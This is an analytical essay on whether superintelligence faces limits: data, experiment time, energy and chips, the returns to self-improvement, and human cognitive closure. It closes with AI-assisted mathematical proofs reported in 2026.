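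As titotal points out, an AI with internet access could look up the known laws of physics. Particular facts are often harder to obtain than general laws. Suppose an AI has chatted with an engineer for a week and wants to guess the engineer's password. It can do better than chance, because some passwords are more common than others and the chat reveals the engineer's language and perhaps some interests. But if the password is the name of the engineer's first cat, and a stranger named the cat before the family adopted it, the chat contains almost no information about the name, and even an ideal learner such as AIXI could only guess. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since he writes in the story that a bit of data reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

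People can also overestimate how much data a task requires. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. This was the estimated wait for the weather across a whole hemisphere to repeat itself almost exactly. AI models learned to forecast from about 40 years of data because they learned how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, so they did not need such a close match. The original estimate may have been correct, but only for forecasts made by matching current weather to past weather.

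### Several theories for the same evidence

The available evidence often fits more than one theory, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Somebody who sees the numbers 2, 4 and 8 may expect 16 next, because each number is double the last. But the gaps between the numbers are 2 and 4, so the next gap could be 6, which gives 14. A more intelligent observer would find more rules that fit, but would still need to see the next number to rule out either of these two.

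In the 1840s, Uranus was straying slightly from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they supposed that another unknown planet was responsible and named it Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist; the fault was in Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's path without an extra planet. The reasoning was much the same in both cases, and astronomers had to look for the planets to learn which time it was right.

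AIXI has a built-in preference for simple theories. Such a preference helps decide which theory to try first, but it doesn't guarantee that the simpler theory is correct. Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's in many ways, but it is less accurate.

In some cases, no possible observation could distinguish between two theories. Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws predict the same events whether the whole universe is at rest in it or moving through it at a steady speed. This sort of underdetermination would hardly matter to an agent with practical aims, because the same actions would serve those aims under either theory. The problem becomes practical when two theories fit every observation so far but predict different results in future, as two theories of how a new drug works might, because someone then has to do an experiment to choose between them.

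### Experiments that take time

Some experiments are slow because the process they measure is slow. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, so watching 30 generations takes a month. A mouse lives for two or three years, so following one through its whole life takes that long. To find out whether a drug taken at 60 prevents dementia at 75, researchers may have to wait 15 years. Running a thousand experiments at once tests more drugs but doesn't shorten the wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts this sort of delay among the factors that would limit even very powerful AI.

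Researchers can sometimes save time by measuring an early sign of the outcome. Trials of HIV drugs, for example, can measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see who dies. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989, a trial that measured deaths found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. A superintelligence might have doubted this reasoning more than the doctors did, but it would still have needed data on whether the drugs saved lives.

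Economies are harder to experiment on than cells. When a central bank raises interest rates, the full effect on prices usually takes more than a year to appear. The bank cannot repeat the same year with a different rate, and people change their behaviour when they learn what the bank intends.

Simulation can replace an experiment when people know the relevant laws, can measure the starting conditions well enough and have enough computing power. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies heavily on simulation to check that its weapons still work, but those simulations draw on data from more than a thousand earlier tests. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, where a laboratory might take months, because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already measured. Chen and colleagues note that AI weather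 models, once trained on decades of records, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models. An AI with this much data can skip many experiments, at least on questions close to the ones people have already studied.

Knowing the laws of physics is sometimes not enough to make a prediction. Titotal's example is the band gap, a property of materials that determines the colour of an LED. In principle, anyone can calculate it from the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But for the 28 electrons in a small sample of table salt, even a coarse grid with ten points in each direction would require 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead. One of the most accurate that titotal describes still gets the band gap of diamond wrong by 8%, and applying it to 1,000 electrons would take about two years on a machine with 128 processor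 cores.

A superintelligence might find much better approximations. The figure of 10⁸⁴ applies to only one method, and a quantum computer would not have to store those numbers one by one. Titotal accepts that nobody knows how much approximations could improve, but argues that nothing guarantees a practical shortcut for every problem.

AI can also speed up the experiments themselves. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, where software chose recipes and robots mixed and heated powders, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists argued that the lab had misidentified many of its products and had discovered no new materials. The robots worked quickly, but the software was much less reliable at identifying what they had made.

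In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% from the previous best. People still had to handle supplies and improve some of the procedures, and the result was for a single protein. The task also suited automation, because each reaction takes hours and a robot can run hundreds side by side.

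If developing a drug takes ten years, six of them spent on trials in patients, an AI that did everything else instantly would still need six years. But around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and a company often has to start again with another candidate. An AI that picked the right drug the first time would save the time spent on failed attempts, even if the successful trials took as long as they do now.

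## Energy, hardware and the returns to more intelligence

As well as waiting for slow experiments, a superintelligence would have to wait for chips and electricity, because people take years to build chip factories, power stations and transmission lines. AI is likely to meet these practical limits long before the physical ones. Today's electronics use far more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's bound, yet developers already struggle to get enough electricity.

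### Electricity, grids and chips

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The agency's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, projected that total consumption would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is roughly 3% of the world's electricity, or an average of 114 gigawatts. Sunlight delivers more than a million times that much power to the Earth, so the difficulty is getting enough electricity to each data centre by the date it is needed, rather than a global shortage of energy.

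Money has been easier to find than grid connections. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expected this to rise by another 75% in 2026. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and names power grids as the real bottleneck. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

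Some of this delay comes from rules. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects in the near term. A regulator could change those rules quickly, but people would still have to manufacture the transformers and build the lines.

Developers in the United States are trying to avoid the queue by building their own gas-fired power stations. This may not be faster, because orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and turbines are now scarce too. A data centre that relies on its own gas supply also needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA also expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

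These shortages explain why the IEA's forecast for 2030 has hardly changed during an investment boom, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The shortages are probably temporary. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts that data centres' electricity demand will quadruple by 2035, to 7% of the world total.

### Effective compute and the falling price of AI

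Electricity use is a poor measure of how fast AI can grow, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same energy. Effective compute takes this into account by multiplying computing power by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade:

- each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power every year
- spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year
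- better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year

These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

A shortage of electricity would slow this growth without stopping it. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips also do 40% more computing per joule each year, roughly the recent pace, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year. That is half the DeepMind estimate, but still nearly 4,000-fold in five years. This assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly with less hardware to test them on, which is doubtful.

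The price of a given capability has been falling even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Genewein and colleagues note that prices also reflect competition between companies, so the fall in prices somewhat overstates technical progress. Assuming only a fourfold yearly fall in computing costs, they calculate that a job costing a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

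Making AI more efficient does not necessarily reduce its total energy use. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but tasks such as generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

None of these trends measures intelligence. If each further gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute yields only one such gain a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either could be true, or anything in between.

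### A model of self-improvement

AI could also help to improve itself. A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of this feedback:

dI/dt = kI^β

Here, I is the intelligence of the best AI system, dI/dt is how fast it is increasing, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent β measures how strongly an AI's intelligence affects the speed of further improvement. If β is zero, smarter systems improve no faster than their predecessors. If β is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed, and if β is 2, doubling the intelligence quadruples the speed.

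For a system that starts at I = 1, the solution is I = e^(kt) when β is 1, and I = [1 + (1 − β)kt]^(1/(1 − β)) otherwise. The table shows how long the system takes to reach various levels if it initially grows at 10% a year.

| Level reached | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| 10 times | 43 years | 23 years | 9 years |
| 100 times | 180 years | 46 years | 9.9 years |
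| 1,000 times | 612 years | 69 years | 9.99 years |

With β below 1, intelligence keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. With β equal to 1, growth is exponential and each tenfold increase takes 23 years. With β above 1, each tenfold increase takes less time than the one before, and in the last column intelligence becomes infinite after exactly ten years. The three paths are hard to tell apart at first, since all of them show growth of 10 to 11% after one year.

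Yudkowsky gave an early example of the explosive case in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This scenario corresponds to the equation with β equal to 2.

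Nothing physical can become infinite, so explosive growth must stop. A real computer has a finite supply of energy and matter, its signals cannot travel faster than light, and new chips take time to make. Genewein and colleagues say that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before it nears the point of becoming infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. The simplest way to add this to the model is to multiply the right-hand side by (1 − I/M), where M is the highest level the system can reach, so that growth slows as I approaches M.

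Finite resources guarantee that an explosion ends, but it could end far above human ability. If β is 2 and M is 1,000 times the starting level, the system still gets halfway to M in about ten years, almost exactly as in the model with no limit.

The model also treats intelligence as a single number, which nobody knows how to measure. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of β therefore means little without a scale on which equal steps are equally useful.

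### Whether research gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that β is unlikely to stay high for long, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping the same rate of progress takes more and more work. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that maintaining Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

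Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research done on it doubles. If AI programs do the research, and their output grows in proportion to the technology's performance, then β = 2 − 1/r. Growth is exponential when r is 1, slower than exponential when r is below 1, and explosive when r is above 1.

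Moore's law is the standard example of research getting harder, yet its r was well above 1. Over about 43 years, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes r about 5 and β about 1.8. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they designed, progress could have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

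This calculation rests on assumptions that favor an intelligence explosion. Better chips also required expensive laboratories and factories, which programs could not have multiplied by copying themselves, and AI algorithms may not improve as steadily as chips did. But Thorstad needs to show that r is below 1, or soon will be, and evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show this.

He has a better argument about what the extra hardware achieves. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady gains in performance. But how large those gains look depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If each doubling in speed adds 50 points, a program that is a thousand times faster gains about 500 points and should score about 95% against the slower version, even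 though 500 points looks like a small gain for a thousandfold increase in computing power.

Walsh, a computer scientist, makes a more abstract case for diminishing returns. If a system first improves by half its original intelligence and each later gain is half the size of the one before, it can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

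Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but a series with no upper bound can be nearly as restrictive in practice as one with a bound. This series grows extremely slowly. A system that followed it would double its intelligence after three improvements but need more than 12,000 to reach ten times its starting level. At one improvement a week, that would take 237 years.

Yampolskiy also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument for superintelligence rests on the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation of AI. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 25 generations are enough for a tenfold increase. Chalmers thought the returns might be even better than this, because small differences in ability between people can lead to very different inventions. Alan Turing, for example,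 helped to invent the computer, while most of his contemporaries invented nothing important. The example supports his point, but Turing was making some of the first discoveries in his field, when by Thorstad's account the easiest ones were still available.

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that performing a task well is different from getting better at learning. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself, but that is no longer a safe generalisation. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has used language models to find faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and better circuits for production chips, both of which AI relies on. They also warn that self-improvement could stall for lack of a good test. A program can check in seconds whether a new algorithm is faster, but nobody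 has a quick and reliable way to measure whether a system has become generally wiser than the people judging it.

### Whether people are already near the limit

Another argument holds that intelligence has a maximum and that people may be close to it. Walsh compares this possible maximum to Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primates' brain and group sizes, which suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have similar limits that nobody would predict from physics. Walsh sees no reason to think people are at such a limit, but little reason to think it must be far above them. He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its intelligence would grow exponentially.

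Technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He argues that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and he asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He also denies that intelligence is one quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but this does not rank squirrels above people on a single scale. Kelly expects many kinds of artificial mind that are each better than people at some things, but none that is better at everything.

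AI performance in chess and Go, and the mathematical proofs that AI models found in late 2026, show that AI can exceed human ability, at least on particular tasks. Kelly's point about many kinds of intelligence is stronger, but it resembles Hoel's claim that specialists will always beat a generalist. One can reply to both that a superintelligence could be a collection of specialised systems.

Sotala answers the argument differently in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that uncertainty limits what any mind can predict, but observes that this gives no reason to think people are close to the limit. He cites research on human expertise, which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become skilled with experience, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers often do not. Forecasters face the same kind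 of problem every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas a parole officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was a mistake, and never learns what would have happened to the prisoners who were not released.

This research partly supports both sides. People who have learned all they can from their feedback have not necessarily reached the limits of intelligence, so an AI that learned from millions of parole cases might do much better. But it too would have to wait for outcomes, and it could not learn from any that nobody recorded.

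François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a mind's abilities depend heavily on its surroundings. In his view, a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would not have invented calculus, because most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Chollet also saw science as a system that already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he argued that scientific progress has been roughly steady, even though the number of people and amount of money devoted to science have grown exponentially. He estimated that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

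Yudkowsky, who published a reply that year, has long pointed to the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large but otherwise similar in design, and the change took only a few million years of evolution. A chimpanzee brought up in a university town still learns no physics, so civilisation cannot explain the whole difference. The growth of science is also a poor guide to what smarter scientists could do, because universities have added researchers without improving their brains. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that extra intelligence brought enormous returns up to the human level, but not that returns continue at the same rate above it, and we have no more intelligent species to compare ourselves with.

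### What more intelligence can speed up

Even if AI became far more intelligent, progress elsewhere might not keep pace. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and that cells would still grow at their own speed.

Dario Amodei, who expects far more from AI than Kelly does, makes much the same point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much a factory would gain from one more worker or one more machine. Amodei asks how much a task would gain from more intelligence, and lists five other factors that can hold it back:

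| Factor | Example | How intelligence might help |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow | Design experiments that need fewer steps |
| The need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and few results to test them | Speed up the construction of better instruments |
| Complexity | The paths of three bodies pulling on one another are chaotic | Very little, if the task is exact long-range prediction |
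| Constraints from people | Clinical trials, laws and habits | Persuade people or find a lawful alternative |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei thinks these factors would dominate at first, but that AI would gradually find ways around many of them. For example, it might invent a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on live animals. He concludes that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days.

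Kelly and Amodei therefore agree that thinking alone is not enough, but disagree about how much of the delay better thinking could remove. Nobody has measured how much it could, and the answer probably differs between fields, since mathematicians need little equipment while geologists who study volcanoes have to wait for eruptions.

In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that Amodei and other industry leaders put too much weight on research. They attributed only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to R&D spending, and expected AI to raise output mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Genewein and colleagues are closer to Amodei. They think even a large population of artificial researchers would have to wait for experiments and new chips, but they find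 it hard to believe that millions of them would make a negligible difference.

Amodei has since become more confident about the speed of AI research itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that within one or two years a generation of AI might build the next one on its own. But in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the following month, he said coding models were so far speeding up the work by perhaps only 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

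### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters who wrote it all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

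If that estimate is right, self-improvement has begun. But we cannot infer β from the estimate, because early growth looks much the same whether it later slows down or explodes. A laboratory could work twice as fast thanks to AI and still find that the next doubling takes longer.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that the evaluation group METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust estimates based on how productive people feel.

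More code does not necessarily mean more finished work either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. If AI speeds up only the coding, these steps take up a growing share of the time.

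AI research has some of the same bottlenecks. If a laboratory spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments to run, making everything else instantaneous would speed it up by only two-thirds. Better judgement about which experiments to run could help more, but current models seem weak at this. When Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

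On the other hand, an AI laboratory does not need millions of people to download its work. A training method that halves the cost of the next model is valuable even if only a dozen engineers use it, so the gap between coding and releases may overstate how much effort is lost there. A more direct test would compare how much computing power successive models need to reach the same score, and record how many people, AI agents and chips each improvement took.

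## Whether some things are beyond any mind's understanding

More computing power and faster research help a mind only with questions it can understand. A dog will not learn calculus, no matter how long someone teaches it. Philosophers disagree about whether some questions are beyond people in the same way. If a superintelligence differed from us only in speed, memory and tools, people could in principle follow anything it worked out. But if it also differed in what it could understand, it might make discoveries that nobody could explain to us, and it might have blind spots of its own.

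### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people have no such gaps in their understanding, and calls them "universal explainers". DYEL's *Universal explainers* summarises this as the idea that any human mind with enough time and the right knowledge can understand any explanation that another human mind can. Deutsch does not expect machines to be different. The online essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his view that "there can be only one type of person".

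Deutsch also claims that, given the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid. If no law forbade some change, such as warming Mars, but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would itself be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every such regularity has an explanation, so the failure would follow from a law of nature, and that law would forbid the change after all.

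If he is right, the laws of nature are the only permanent limits on a superintelligence, and on people too. But the phrase "given the right knowledge" makes the claim weaker than it sounds. No law of physics stops a thief from opening a safe on the first try, but the right knowledge in this case is the safe's 30-digit combination, which the thief may never find.

The claim about understanding rests on a separate argument about computers. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a simple kind of computer, called a universal computer, can carry out any calculation that follows definite steps, if it has enough time and memory. The brain is a physical object, so Deutsch thinks a universal computer could simulate it. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any program, one step at a time. So if a superintelligence's thinking is a program, a person could in principle work through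 it. The superintelligence would differ from the person only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both by using computers.

At one step a second, a person would need more than 30 billion years to do what a mid-2020s supercomputer does in one second. The bigger problem is that carrying out a program is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Searle meant this as an argument against AI in general, but one can reject that conclusion and still accept that the man himself has not learned Chinese.

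Every laptop is a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, yet Deutsch did not think that the laptops of 2011 could explain anything, because nobody had written the right program. So the ability to explain must come from a mind's software, and the Church-Turing thesis doesn't show that human software can explain everything. Mathematicians know exactly what a universal computer can do because they have a precise definition of a computable function, but nobody has a comparable definition of an explanation.

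Deutsch's supporters often add that people can build tools to extend their understanding. A review on the website Fourmilab lists scientific instruments, computers and perhaps "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". Including descendants weakens Deutsch's position, because anything that only they could understand would be beyond us.

### Questions that may be closed to people

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in a 1989 paper on consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that human minds are closed to it. He argues that we can't find this property by looking inward, which shows us only our experiences, or by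 examining a brain, which shows us only its cells. Theorizing about what we observe in the brain doesn't lead to it either, because explaining those observations only ever requires more physical properties.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Genes that allow an embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. He argues that the inborn structure that lets children learn a human language quickly would likewise make some other possible languages very hard for them. He expects our ability to form scientific theories to have limits for the same reason. Rats can learn many mazes, but he says they can't learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which people may be able to solve, from "mysteries", which they can't.

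Deutsch says that believing in such mysteries amounts to believing in the supernatural, because it means part of the world has no explanation. But this does not follow. Electrons are not supernatural just because monkeys can't understand them, and McGinn insists that the property he has in mind is an ordinary part of nature. A better reply to McGinn would be that people, unlike monkeys, have language, writing and mathematics, which let them build concepts that evolution never gave them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the related point that a monkey is not even puzzled by electrons, while people can at least ask McGinn's question.

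Physics partly supports this reply. Nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared humans for quantum mechanics, yet physicists use it every day. Chomsky would answer that physicists have settled for theories they can understand and have given up on making the world itself intelligible. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as understanding. It is also hard to settle with examples, because nobody can describe an idea that people are unable to have.

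An artificial mind would probably have gaps in its understanding too, but they need not match ours. Any system that learns from limited data has to favour some patterns over others, and it may never consider the right one. Today's language models learned mostly from human writing, so they probably share many of our concepts and some of our blind spots. A system that learned mainly from raw measurements might form concepts that no person has thought of, and lack some that every child has. Engineers can also enlarge an AI's memory, give it new senses or retrain it, and nobody can yet do much of this to a brain.

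The arguments from human evolution therefore don't show that any question is beyond every possible mind. Gödel's and Turing's theorems apply to every reasoner that follows fixed rules, but they limit what it can prove or compute rather than what it can understand. For example, people understand the halting problem even though no program can solve it.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that together greatly outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in a way that extra speed would not provide.

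Bostrom's evidence for the last form comes partly from other animals. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not invent algebra. He also mentions otherwise intelligent people who lack one specific ability, such as recognising social cues. All humans might lack other useful abilities without noticing, because nobody would have them for comparison. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually build the others, so the differences matter most in the short run.

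Some critics object that a difference in the "quality" of intelligence is just better equipment. They argue that the advantages people usually list for AI (faster processors, larger memories and instant sharing between copies) let a machine do the same kind of thinking on a larger scale, just as a crane does the same job as an arm. According to one version of the objection, there are eight basic ways of dealing with incomplete or conflicting information, and there could not be a ninth. Under its proposed test, a result isn't intelligent if the machine could not explain it to people even with unlimited time.

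The objection puts too much weight on the basic operations. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single type of logic gate, so a pocket calculator and a chess computer can use the same parts, arranged differently. The proposed test is also odd because it makes a machine's intelligence depend on who is trying to understand it, and a dog's failure to follow an eclipse forecast doesn't make the forecast less intelligent.

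The critics are right that quality is hard to detect from outside. If a machine solved in an hour a problem that people would have solved in a thousand years, we could not tell from its success alone whether it had a new kind of ability or was simply faster.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics allows a partial test, because finding, checking and understanding a result are separate achievements. In 2026, AI helped make several discoveries that generations of mathematicians had missed.

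The first was in geometry. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Experts could therefore follow the argument once they had it. People may have missed it partly because they were trying to prove Erdős's conjecture, which was false.

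The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It says that if the formulas pass a calculus test guaranteeing that nearby inputs never give the same output, then no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are. On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three numbers in each list. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the formulas.

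The formulas fit on three lines, and anyone can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick but thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. More than a thousand terms have to cancel, and the formulas have far fewer coefficients to adjust.

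Mathematicians soon had an explanation. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different pairs give the same product. But under a condition that keeps the factors distinct, a small change to a pair cannot swap one factor for another, so pairs that are close together give different products. The counterexample is this multiplication written in another form. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why the step that turns the pairs into ordinary lists of three numbers works.

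In this case, a greater intelligence could have done much better than people at finding the formulas, but very little better at understanding them. Nobody found them for 87 years, yet a good undergraduate can check them.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a harder test. It implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would need them. It relied on hidden connections between existing concepts, and human experts understood it within two weeks.

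On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and came without a readable paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independently written checking programs accepted it within a day. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results that appeared together. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

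In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede describe the understanding that is missing from such a proof. For most of history, mathematicians could not prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and they could pass those ideas on. The lack of this understanding is a good reason to want a readable proof, but not to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

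The main obstacle to understanding the proof seems to be its length. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need 16 years to read its 17 million lines. But much of that length was unnecessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, which would take 26 days to read at the same pace. Reading it would not guarantee understanding it. Rubinstein's unfinished guide runs to 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove.

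Mathematicians have also found no concept in the proof that people seem unable to grasp. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Perhaps no single person knows all of that, but mathematicians collectively do. So far, the proof looks more like the work of what Bostrom calls speed or collective superintelligence than of a new kind of mind.

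This supports Deutsch's view only modestly. Claude learned from human mathematics and worked for months with an expert, so we should expect it to use human concepts. Every formal proof also breaks down into small steps that a person can check, so mathematics is an unlikely place to find ideas that people can't understand.

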